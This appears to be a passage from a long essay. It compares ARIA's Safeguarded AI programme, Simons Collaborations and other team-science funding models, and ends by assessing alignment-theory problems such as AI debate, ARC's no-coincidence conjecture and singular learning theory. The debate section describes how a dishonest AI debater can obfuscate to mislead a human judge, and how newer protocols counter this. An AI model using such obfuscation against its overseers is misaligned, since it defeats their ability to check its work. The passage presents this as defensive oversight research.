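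In Dalrymple's plan, people and AI systems first build a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI will act, such as an electricity grid, and write a specification of what counts as safe. An AI then searches for a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, and a simple, trusted program checks the proof. The system goes into use only if it passes. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

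One of his sample specifications amounts to

P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

Only harm that would not have happened without the AI counts against it, and the harm it prevents does not offset this. A grid controller that saved many people from injury would still fail if it injured one other person in every 5,000 runs.

The proof can take the form of a certificate, which may be hard to find but is easy to check. Suppose a controller is managing an overloaded power line. Every minute, the overload rises by one step with probability 1/4 or falls by one step with probability 3/4. The danger is over when it reaches zero, and the line fails if it reaches ten. Instead of following every possible sequence of rises and falls, an AI could propose a formula for the risk at level x:

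V(x) = 3^(x − 10)

V equals 1 at level ten, where the line fails. At any lower level it triples if the overload rises and shrinks to a third if the overload falls, so its average a minute later is

1/4 × 3V + 3/4 × V/3 = V.

V is never negative and does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. For a line that starts one step over, this is 1/19,683, or about 0.00005, which is within the limit. For a line that starts two steps over, it is about 0.00015, so the certificate does not show that the line is safe enough. Mathematicians call V a supermartingale. According to ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a project on such certificates.

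The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the overload really rises with probability 1/3, a line that starts one step over will fail about once in 1,000 times, which is ten times the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple wanted people to audit the models and each proof to cover a family of them, for example every probability from 1/4 to 1/3. Covering a family makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain, and the controller in the example would no longer pass.

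For systems too complicated to prove safe in advance, he suggested checking each action just before the AI takes it. The checker has to confirm that, after the action, a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety. If the checker cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

### Three claims and a political hope

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas. Each was meant to answer a particular reason for thinking that the plan would fail.

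| Area | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that experts in other fields can use to model their own systems |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets a specification would be uncompetitive | A controller that outperforms uncertified ones in a simulation |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation that runs one in practice |

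He also hoped that a successful demonstration might lead countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven safety limits until the world had good defences against rogue AI. He analysed this choice with a simple game-theoretic model. In his most ambitious scenario, the agreement could hold if the world developed those defences in less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

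### Making the theory fit together

ARIA began with theory because most of the plan depended on it. Its call for theory proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, with £1.9 million planned for a second phase. Applications closed on May 28, 2024, and ARIA planned to notify applicants on July 10.

Each applicant had to propose one problem that was "plausibly critical" to the plan, define success precisely and compare two or three ways of tackling it. Applicants also had to explain how the work differed from what they would do without ARIA's money. They did not have to solve, or even fully understand, the programme's whole problem. Approaches that fitted badly with probability or causal reasoning were unlikely to succeed. Expert reviewers advised on the proposals, but ARIA's programme manager was responsible for selecting a portfolio and justifying the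 choices internally.

ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but its list now has 22 theory projects. If all of them had shared the first year's budget equally, each would have received about £159,000. Most project leaders work at universities, but two are independent researchers and a few work at companies or small research organisations. Vanessa Kosoy's project, Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, is alignment theory, but many of the others come from category theory, probability and the study of programming languages.

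The teams were supposed to produce a single dissertation-length document defining a common language for models, specifications and proofs. ARIA compared it to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which led to SQL, the standard language of databases. The language would have to express many kinds of model that specialists normally use separately, from differential equations to the networks that describe business processes.

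ARIA used several methods to make the teams' work fit together. The document was to have one lead author, who appears to be Ohad Kammar of the University of Edinburgh, the leader of the project on the core representation. The teams were to meet every quarter and look for ways to adjust their ideas to fit together. A team that found it was working on the wrong problem could change it after discussion with the programme manager and probably with other teams. Dalrymple expected such changes every quarter or even every month.

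Twice a year, ARIA would confidentially survey the teams about each other. It wanted to know whether a team used the others' results, whether they used its results, and how well it collaborated. ARIA aimed to estimate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one participant adds to a joint result. If two teams' results are worth nothing separately and £10 million together, each team has a Shapley value of £5 million. A survey can only approximate this value, and it could undervalue a team with a good idea that nobody else has used yet.

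### Stopping an £18 million competition

The machine learning area was the programme's largest commitment, at £18 million, about 30% of the total budget. ARIA planned to give all of it to one non-profit organisation, which would train AI systems to build the models and find the proofs. It first offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed the final competition on June 27, 2025.

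ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November 28. The last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay for. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select nobody.

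It had not occurred to him that he could cancel. The technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved it on a call. Four people had redirected almost a third of the programme's money after two conversations.

Later events support their reasoning. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post written on ARIA's behalf, reports that the organisation behind the proof checker Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. Such training was one of the things the £18 million was meant to fund.

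### A new manager and a new target

The applications area changed next. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) had announced two of the area's first projects, one of which would test AI systems that analyse business processes. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA had planned a second phase in which teams would use safeguarded systems in fields like these.

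In early 2026 it dropped that phase and turned to cybersecurity, while letting the existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains the change. The applications were meant to show that a restricted service with safety guarantees carried much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not release high-risk AI openly, which ARIA considers falsified.

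Dalrymple also decided to become the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as manager. The theory teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives.

In her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million into the first area, now called tooling. She also gave up on timely international agreement on gatekeepers, because it had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents by making proofs about important systems much cheaper. Large groups of AI agents would use its tools to work on a proof in parallel, while people concentrated on whether the specifications and assumptions were right.

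The choice of cybersecurity has a precedent. About ten years earlier, DARPA's HACMS programme had used mathematically verified software in real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive. Such proofs have taken too much human effort to be practical for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

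ARIA invited proposals from May 18 to July 1, 2026. It offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that would build verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack what they built, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). By early December it was funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

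The theory has produced less that an outsider can judge. In May 2026, Ammann still described the common language as something the programme aimed to deliver. But there are signs that the teams are working together. Her reading list includes an April 2026 paper on how to combine certificates for the parts of a system, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate theory projects. ARIA says it is building and testing the toolkit, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

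### One person's bet

Much of this depended on Dalrymple's judgement. He wrote the thesis and had the main say in which teams to fund, and the call discouraged approaches that clashed with his. A funder that relies on many reviewers will usually back several competing ideas, so some may survive if others fail. ARIA's theory teams were instead developing parts of a single system. If nobody can write a trustworthy model of the world, most of those parts lose their intended use, however good the mathematics is. The plan also depended on Dalrymple's expectations about AI progress, which proved wrong in less than two years.

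Supporters of the ARPA model can reply that a clear bet is easier to test and abandon. Dalrymple had set out in advance what each part of the programme was for, so he could tell when the machine learning area had lost its purpose. ARIA then cancelled it before spending the £18 million. A committee funding loosely related projects might never have noticed that one of its assumptions had failed. The plan also continued after its designer left the manager's job.

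I find this reply only half convincing on the record so far.

ARIA quickly abandoned an expensive commitment because of progress elsewhere, and none of its own experiments had failed. Since it dropped the second phase of applications, it may not find out by the end of 2027 whether a grid operator would trust a gatekeeper. Its central claim, that people can specify safety in the real world, is still largely untested, and that part of the programme received the £18 million. ARIA said that its "conviction in the vision" had not changed. A manager who can revise the goal as well as the projects can usually find a version of the goal that still looks achievable.

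The results of the cybersecurity projects will be harder to reinterpret. According to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, a separate team will attack each verified system. But a successful attack might exploit something outside the proof's stated assumptions, and the builders could then say that their proof was correct, much as the controller's proof was correct about a power line that did not exist.

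## Collaboration director and programme manager compared

A collaboration director and a programme manager each set the direction of several teams, but their powers differ greatly once the work has started. ARIA took £18 million away from one part of its programme after two conversations. A Simons Collaboration director could not do that, because they have no shared money to move.

### Who decides what

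| Decision | Simons Collaboration | ARPA model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The director proposes it, and the foundation accepts or refuses | The programme manager writes a thesis and invites proposals for each part |
| Choosing the people | The director picks the PIs before the grant starts | The manager picks teams from those that apply, and can add others later |
| Moving money | Each PI spends a separate award, and the director has no reserve | The manager can cut one team's budget and spend the money elsewhere |
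| Stopping a line of work | The director can persuade a PI to stop, but only the foundation can end the funding | The manager can redirect a team or end its contract |
| Judging success | The foundation judges scientific impact in year four | The manager judges each team against agreed milestones every few months |

The Simons Foundation lets applicants choose the problem. It named no topics in its call for the awards made in 2025. The three awards went to teams working on black holes, a probabilistic foundation for quantum field theory, and neural networks, according to the foundation's *Annual Meeting 2025* (2025). A programme manager chooses the topic first and may need to recruit people who have never worked on it. The foundation occasionally does something similar. It set up a programme to fill gaps in the science of solar radiation management, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting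 sunlight, and a steering committee picks the projects.

The Simons Foundation makes the director responsible for "deciding on research directions and personnel as the collaboration evolves", though in practice the separate awards limit this authority. If a PI drifts away from the shared problem, the director can argue, hold a workshop on the neglected question or invite a visitor who works on it, but cannot stop paying the PI's postdoc.

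PIs at the same university are a partial exception. The director may put them all on one award with one budget, which presumably makes it easier to shift money between them. A director who wants more control therefore has a reason to recruit locally.

The mathematics and physics division chose not to give directors a reserve, and other funders need not copy that choice. The foundation's autism programme let directors change each investigator's funding. A director who could hold back a tenth of a $2 million annual budget would have $200,000, enough for two extra postdocs at $80,000 each plus overhead.

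The director and the programme manager both have a stake in the progress they describe. The director writes the annual report on a project he or she designed. The manager has no students or papers at risk and so can judge the teams with more detachment, but he or she wrote the thesis that guides the teams' work.

### The renewal record

The eight finished collaborations on the foundation's list began between 2014 and 2017, and each ran for at least seven years, so the foundation must have renewed all of them. The fusion collaboration also had its full seven years, and the algorithmic fairness collaboration has passed its fourth year.

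At least two other collaborations have outlasted their first four years. The Simons Foundation announced one on ultra-quantum matter in June 2019 (*Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on Ultra-Quantum Matter*, 2019), and the team's calendar included an annual meeting in January 2026, according to the foundation. It announced another, on symmetry in mathematics and physics, in June 2021 (*Foundation Announces the Simons Collaboration on Global Categorical Symmetries*, 2021), and that team was still meeting in November 2026, according to the foundation's *Global Categorical Symmetries*. Both meetings came after the usual twelve-month extension for spending leftover money would have ended.

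That makes twelve apparent renewals and no known refusal. The eight finished collaborations are better evidence than the other four, because a search for teams that are still meeting finds only those that survived. A team that started between 2018 and 2020 and failed its review would probably have finished by 2024 and should also be on the list, but no such team is. However, the foundation may be slow to update the list, since it does not yet include the fusion collaboration, whose funding ended in August 2025.

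How tough could the review be and still produce this record? If the foundation refused a share q of renewals, independently of each other, the chance of eight renewals in a row would be

(1 − q)⁸.

The chance that no collaboration would have been stopped so far is 0.4% if the review stops half of them, 17% if it stops a fifth, and 43% if it stops a tenth. So the review is very unlikely to be severe, but it could stop one team in ten on average and not have stopped any yet.

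This may be because the foundation chooses so carefully at the start that few teams deserve to lose their money, or because the review is lenient. In the round that produced the mirror symmetry collaboration, nearly 100 teams applied and two won.

Careful selection explains the quality of the researchers better than the success of their projects. Some attempts at problems this hard ought to look unpromising after four years. But the foundation evaluates "scientific impact" when deciding on renewals, and a group of excellent mathematicians with $8 million will nearly always have had some impact by then, even if they are no closer to their original goal. The foundation could therefore apply this test quite strictly and still renew almost everyone.

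The mirror symmetry collaboration shows how hard it is to apply a stricter test. In March 2020, some months after the collaboration's fourth year, Yuri Tschinkel, who directed the foundation's mathematics and physics division, told the Simons Foundation that the team had made "tremendous progress" and might well achieve its original aim within the seven years. The team did not achieve it in that time. Tschinkel is a mathematician and hedged his forecast sensibly, but he had no way to measure how much of the proof was missing.

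In May 2021, about three months before its first four years ended, the Simons Collaboration on Arithmetic Geometry, Number Theory, and Computation learned that it would receive $6 million to continue until August 2024, according to the collaboration's *The Simons Foundation Renews the Collaboration*. That is $2 million a year, about the same as before the review.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The foundation could settle much of the question by saying how often its reviewers wanted to stop a collaboration and what changes it demanded before renewing one. The prospect of a review may also help by itself, if it leads a director to drop a weak line of work in year three, before outside scientists review the collaboration in year four.

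A funder that copies this grant model should budget for seven years. If there is a 10% chance that renewal is refused, the expected cost of a full-sized collaboration is $8 million + 0.9 × $6 million = $13.4 million, only $0.6 million less than the $14 million it would cost with no review.

### The cost of distance

Most Simons Collaborations span several universities, which some evidence suggests makes research harder. In 2005, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, who study how scientists organise their work, examined 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation had supported under one programme in 1998 and 1999. Projects with investigators from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but those with investigators from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, according to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected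 Papers on The Science of Science*. "Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be small. Meeting in person reduced the problem only slightly.

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, repeated the study with 491 projects. They counted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students, and asked what the investigators had done to coordinate. Projects did better when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Investigators spread over more universities did less of this, and their projects had fewer outcomes.

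The two researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether the lack of coordination accounted for the poorer results. They checked how much the link between the number of universities and the outcomes weakened when they compared projects with similar amounts of coordination, and concluded that insufficient coordination explained the link.

If that is right, distance itself does little harm to a team that coordinates well. But nobody assigned projects to one university or five at random. Investigators may have looked farther away for partners on harder problems, and people may stop talking to each other because their project is failing. Papers by authors at several universities also tend to have the highest impact when one of the universities is a leading one, which is true of nearly every Simons team.

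The number of pairs of universities rises faster than the number of universities, because n universities form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The five institutions in the arithmetic geometry collaboration formed 10 pairs, while the ten in the fusion collaboration formed 45. Somebody has to know which few of these pairs need to work together closely.

Some of the obstacles are administrative. One researcher told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers prevented one university from moving equipment to a partner university that needed it for their joint project. Differences in term dates and intellectual property rules also get in the way, and most scientists have never been trained in management.

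The Simons Collaborations' annual meetings and paid administrators partly make up for the distance between members, but a director can avoid much of the problem by finding the necessary people nearby. The 2005 result on disciplines suggests that people from different fields can work together well, particularly if they share a campus, which is encouraging for projects like It from Qubit.

### Twenty-two laboratories without a captain

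The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) needed much closer coordination than any of the theory teams. It began in 2017 with about $14 million from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the Simons Foundation, according to Physics Today's *Neuroscientists network to study the whole brain*. Its members wanted to map activity across the whole mouse brain during a decision. In their founding paper, *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, they also hoped to create a template for other collaborations.

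The IBL has neither a programme manager nor a director who sets the agenda alone. "No one is really captain," Matteo Carandini of University College London said in the Simons Foundation's *Building a New Model for Neuroscience Research* (2022). The IBL's 22 laboratories use a system called sociocracy, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects, and members may object only if the proposal could harm the collaboration. Working groups handle particular areas, such as data or publications.

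The members first had to agree on a task for the mice. Theorists wanted a demanding task that would produce rich data, while experimentalists wanted one that mice in a dozen laboratories could learn. After heated arguments, they compromised. The mouse sees a striped pattern on its left or right and turns a wheel to report the side. The pattern is sometimes faint, and it appears more often on one side for a while, so the mouse has to use recent experience as well as what it sees.

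The first few laboratories to try the task got very different results. A working group listed about 50 possible causes, including temperature, humidity, the animals' age and the protein in their food, and spent six months standardising these factors across the laboratories. Ines Laranjeira, a technician, noticed that the laboratories were feeding their mice different diets and insisted on identical food. The problems went away, though Carandini pointed out that the group had changed several other things at the same time. In the end, an algorithm could not identify from the data which laboratory had produced them.

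The collaboration published these results in May 2021, about four years after it started. Its first paper on brain recordings was still in preparation in January 2022. A reviewer in year four who counted discoveries about the brain would have found few, even though the members had just done something the chair of their advisory board considered almost impossible.

Such a team also needs staff whom a grant for professors and postdocs might not cover. The IBL started with three research software engineers and now has about three times as many, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science* (2026). They build tools that work in every laboratory and run dozens of automatic checks on the data. Somebody looking at the data found a fault that the checks had missed, in which the recordings lost a few milliseconds every second.

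Rank was a poor guide to who would spot a problem. The senior scientists did not prioritise a fault in synchronising the cameras until Olivier Winter, a programmer from the oil industry, warned that it was corrupting data. The leaders had at first left him out of discussions about software. The IBL later gave votes to representatives of the staff and the researchers. Anne Churchland, a founding member, still worries that a few outspoken people can keep others from being heard.

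The members have not solved the problem of credit either. The IBL is the first author of its main joint papers, but a young scientist looking for a job needs to be first author of something. So postdocs also run personal projects, and the joint papers include a table of who did what. Dan Birman, a former IBL postdoc, would like hiring committees to read that table before the list of authors, but neither a director nor a manager can make them do so.

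The IBL's experience suggests that a large group can coordinate its work without a boss who controls the money. But its members all agreed that something was wrong if the same experiment gave different results in two laboratories. Theorists often have no such test, and those who disagree about definitions could all consent to a plan that lets each of them carry on as before. Most of this account also comes from the IBL's members and one of its funders, and nobody has run the same project under a manager for comparison.

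### Why the cases cannot show what the grants caused

To know what a grant caused, one would have to know what the same people would have done without it. Comparing winners with losers does not answer this, because the foundation picks people whom it expects to do well:

difference between winners and losers = effect of the grant + difference that would have existed anyway.

Suppose each winning team later writes 60 important papers and each losing team writes 40. If each winning team would have written 55 without the grant, the grant accounts for only 5 of the 20 extra papers.

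The second term is likely to be large in mathematics and physics. Juan Maldacena, Maxim Kontsevich and John Preskill were famous before they joined a Simons Collaboration, and nearly all the members could apply for other money. Acknowledgements help show who paid for a paper, but not whether it would have been written without that money. Landreman and Paul credited their magnetic fields to a single Simons grant, but even that work might have appeared a year or two later with government money.

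Nobody has followed a comparison group for any of the six collaborations and programmes described above. Evaluations of team grants elsewhere often come from the funder. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten years of research that included many team projects, but it was written mostly by employees of the US National Institutes of Health, which ran the programme. Insiders know the projects best, but they also have reasons to judge them favourably.

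A better study would compare the teams that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly missed one. A panel can rarely tell the last winner from the first loser with any confidence, so the two teams should be about equally good. If the winners do much better over the next ten years, the grant is the most likely reason. The foundation presumably has the records to do this. Because the number of papers is a weak measure of theoretical work, researchers could instead count only papers by pairs of members who had never written together before, or ask specialists to judge each team's best result without knowing who had won.

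The main difficulty is the small number of awards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, the groups must differ by about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations,

where n is the number of teams in each group. The foundation has made fewer than 30 of these awards in mathematics and physics. With 25 winners and 25 losers, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average winner ahead of nearly four-fifths of the losers. Most winners were probably not close to the line, so the usable sample would be smaller still. Several funders would have to pool their records.

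The foundation has better numbers for studying its grants to individuals. The Simons Foundation reported that it received 560 applications for its travel grants to mathematicians in 2025 and made 179 awards. It could study the applicants who narrowly missed an award fairly soon. The results would provide some evidence about the value of funding individuals, but little about the value of funding teams.

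Comparing winners with near misses also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the collaboration's structure, because the losing teams get neither the $8 million nor the meetings, shared agenda and director. Andrew Millis's remark that the foundation could have split the same money into individual grants suggests a more direct experiment. The foundation could take teams it considers equally good, fund half of them as collaborations, and give the members of the other teams the same sums separately, with no duty to work together. Collecting enough teams might take twenty years, and few applicants would want to be in the second group. But the experiment would test the claim behind the programme, that scientists achieve more when funded as a collaboration than when funded individually.

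Comparing Simons directors with ARPA-style managers is harder still, because the two kinds of funder choose different problems and nobody has given the same theoretical problem to both a director and a manager. Goldstein and Kearney could compare projects within ARPA-E, where every project had a manager.

### The case for each form

Jim Simons recalled thinking that "large-scale, goal-driven collaboration" might help advance certain areas of science, according to the Simons Foundation. Defenders of his model would add that the people who understand a problem should decide what to try next. The director works on the problem every day, hears about a failed approach long before it would appear in a quarterly report, and will spend the rest of their career among the colleagues who judge the result. A postdoc can try something that may take three years because nobody will cancel the project during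 the first year.

The cubic fourfold proof is a good example for them. A manager with a list of milestones for proving mirror symmetry might reasonably have told Kontsevich to stop working on cubics and return to the milestones. No manager could have scheduled the missing formula, which came from outside the team.

Advocates of the ARPA model observe that experts rarely close down their own line of research. A director chooses colleagues, writes papers with them and will need their goodwill after the grant ends, so many directors would hesitate to cut a colleague's budget even if they had the power. A programme manager can make that cut, has to defend it to the agency, and leaves after a few years. If the decision turns out badly, everybody knows who made it. In a group of equals, a weak project can survive because nobody is responsible for stopping it.

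Cummings and Kiesler also argue that someone has to make the parts of a project fit together. John Sulston, who ran one of the largest centres in the Human Genome Project, which read the whole sequence of human DNA, recalled that "at first everyone did everything". In their account, he came to see that it was more efficient to hire people with different skills and divide the work between them. Scientists may never make that change on their own, because each of them would have to give up part of the work they enjoy.

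The strength of both arguments depends on the scientific problem. The power to stop a project is useful when failure can be detected early, as in stellarator design, where a manager could have checked the symmetry error every month. It is much less useful in pure mathematics, where a team without a proof may be either stuck or nearly finished.

The power to make teams' work fit together is valuable if they are building one thing. The groups in the Many Electron Problem could each keep their own method because they only had to compare answers. ARIA's theory teams need a single language for models and proofs, so if two teams propose incompatible versions, someone has to choose. In a Simons Collaboration, each team could keep developing its own version for seven years. That is wasteful if the aim is a shared tool, but a sensible precaution while nobody knows which version is right.

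## Whether the form suits open problems in alignment theory

In much of alignment theory, nobody yet knows which version of a problem is the right one, and researchers disagree about which questions matter as well as about the answers. The Simons Foundation's criteria are therefore harder for them to meet than for number theorists. A team needs a recent advance that makes its problem easier to attack, a goal that experts would accept as a major milestone, and a measurable first goal. Four of the field's best-known problems meet these criteria to very different degrees.

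### Debate between AIs

Suppose an AI writes a huge computer program that nobody has time to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second AI criticize the work while the first defends it. The critic challenges one claim, the defender breaks it into smaller claims, the critic challenges one of those, and so on, until a person only has to settle something small, such as which version of a software library a server is running.

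A dishonest debater can exploit these rules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The dishonest debater claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime, divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that a factor exists. But finding it would mean breaking a widely used form of encryption, so the honest debater does not know which interval to challenge.

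Under their new rules, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part where the estimate looks wrong and earns a reward in proportion to the error. With 100 intervals and one hidden factor, the estimator can give each interval a 99% chance of being empty. For nearly every interval the prover might pick, that estimate is off by only one percentage point, so the trick earns the prover almost nothing. The proof relies on a form of outcome indistinguishability, an idea from algorithmic fairness.

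The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, one in which small errors in the parts rarely change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

Suppose that 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies find this. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If we choose the 17 at random, each of the 66 is wrong with probability 17/66, or about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies find that the drug works, a single error is enough, and ρ is 50.

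With d levels of splitting, an honest prover with stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question. A prover that answers correctly only a fraction a of the time can be limited to about a/ρ^(d+1), so developers could tell from the prover's score whether training had worked. But the computation the estimator needs grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, and for ten parts this is a factor of about a billion.

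*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic can win at once by showing that the defender's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise the critic picks one of the supporting claims at random, and the debate continues there. If the claim about the drug is false, a random pick from the 66 studies exposes the lie about a quarter of the time. With three such levels, about one debate in 64 would catch it, whereas checking everything would mean checking 99³, or 970,299, claims. Honesty is now the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not look inside.

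These results assume that the debaters already know how to win. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) asked how they would learn what a judge accepts. In some cases two opposed debaters never learn, while two cooperating ones succeed after a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. Some problems take only d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts raise that number to something proportional to dk. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels eventually lead to only a little more than k mistakes. Ignoring constant factors, if d is 10 and k is 100, that means roughly 1,000 mistakes in debate and fewer than 200 in ordinary online learning.

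Debate clearly has a recent advance, and it has measurable first goals, such as the number of human judgements a protocol needs or the number of wrong verdicts it can tolerate. It is less certain that researchers would agree on a milestone. Complexity theorists would recognise a protocol that gets round the lower bound, but other alignment researchers might doubt that a theorem about idealised judges applies to tired people rating an AI's work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes a rival approach and looks for a method with a single AI, on the grounds that debate needs two equally able AIs, both with the right incentives and at least one truthful.

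### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has an informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics should have a reason. Eric Neyman proposed a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit.

Some circuits turn each string of 3n bits into another, with no two inputs giving the same output. For such a circuit, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so, so we would expect about 1,000 matches. The chance of none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

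ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short hint. The program would accept any circuit with the coincidence if given the right hint, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. The hint serves as the reason for the coincidence. It has to identify some structure that random circuits nearly always lack, but it doesn't have to prove that the coincidence holds.

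A trained neural network is a similar coincidence, because random parameters would almost never predict text so well. ARC wants short explanations of such facts that a computer can use. Its current target, according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on random samples would. If a network fails once in a billion uses, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an explanation of how the network works might reveal the problem. The team has begun with small networks with random parameters, according to *Low probability estimation*.

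This problem has the clearest milestone of the four, which is to prove or disprove the conjecture. It also has a good first goal, since anyone can compare ARC's predictions with those from sampling. The recent advance is less substantial. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones, but no approach has yet produced a series of results. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

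Even the milestone might change. If somebody found a checking program that satisfied the conjecture for an uninteresting reason, ARC would probably revise the statement, because it wants explanations of neural networks. A single exact question about circuits also hardly needs a team of professors for seven years, since one specialist or an AI might settle it in a month.

### Singular learning theory

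Many different parameter settings can make a neural network compute exactly the same function. Classical statistics mostly assumes that this does not happen. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for cases where it does.

The theory measures how much room a solution has. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and its error is a² + b². Only about 0.008% of the settings have an error below 0.0001. If the error is (ab)² instead, about 5.6% do, because it is enough for either parameter to be small. A number λ, the learning coefficient, describes how quickly this room shrinks as one demands a smaller error. For an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings by how well they fit the data, the best solution is roughly the one with the lowest

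F = nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of examples and L is the average error per example. Suppose one solution's average error is 0.01 lower than another's, but its λ is 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the advantage from the better fit is 10 and the penalty for the extra complexity is about 69, so the learner selects the simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is about 92, so the learner selects the solution that fits better.

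Such switches matter for alignment because two solutions can behave alike on the training data and differently elsewhere. With a theory of when they happen, developers might know when to intervene. The nonprofit Timaeus has applied these ideas to networks with billions of parameters, according to the launch announcement of Resolution, a larger nonprofit that Timaeus's researchers have since joined. Resolution's founders concede that the theory may reveal the "knobs" of training without showing how to set them.

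That work counts as a recent advance, although Resolution's founders are describing their own research. A team could also set itself a demanding first goal, such as predicting the step at which a network will switch before the training run begins, and then checking the prediction. But the formula describes an idealised learner, whereas engineers train networks by many small corrections. Researchers have not agreed on which theorem would bridge that gap, or on what a finished theory would look like. The foundation would probably also ask why it should fund a second team whose work is so close to that of Surya Ganguli's team, which began studying the physics of learning in 2025.

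### Agents inside the world they reason about

Most decision theory treats an agent as separate from its problem, like a chess program that changes the board but can't be changed by anything on it. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world it has to predict. It is much smaller than that world, so it can't store a complete model of it. It may also have copies, and somebody may rewrite its code.

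Theorists have no generally accepted account of what "if the program did this" should mean for a program that can read its own code, and this causes trouble even in simple choices. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and decides by looking for proofs about what its own code will lead to. A person would take the $10. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so if the program takes the $5, the statement "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. A badly designed program can find a proof of that statement, take the $5 because of it, and thereby make it true.

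A Simons Collaboration on alignment theory would be premature. The field's best-known advances are about a decade old. They include a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and theorems showing that programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate safely. There is no agreed milestone, so a team would have to choose a definition before it could measure its progress. The same was true in algorithmic fairness, but researchers there had a public dispute and a set of working definitions to start from. ARIA's Safeguarded AI included Vanessa Kosoy's related project, but as one of 22 theory projects.

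### An imaginary application

Debate has the best chance of the four. Imagine a team that sent the foundation a letter in October 2026 about debates with fallible judges. Its main question is which problems a person with limited time and accuracy can train an AI to answer truthfully by judging debates. It has four aims:

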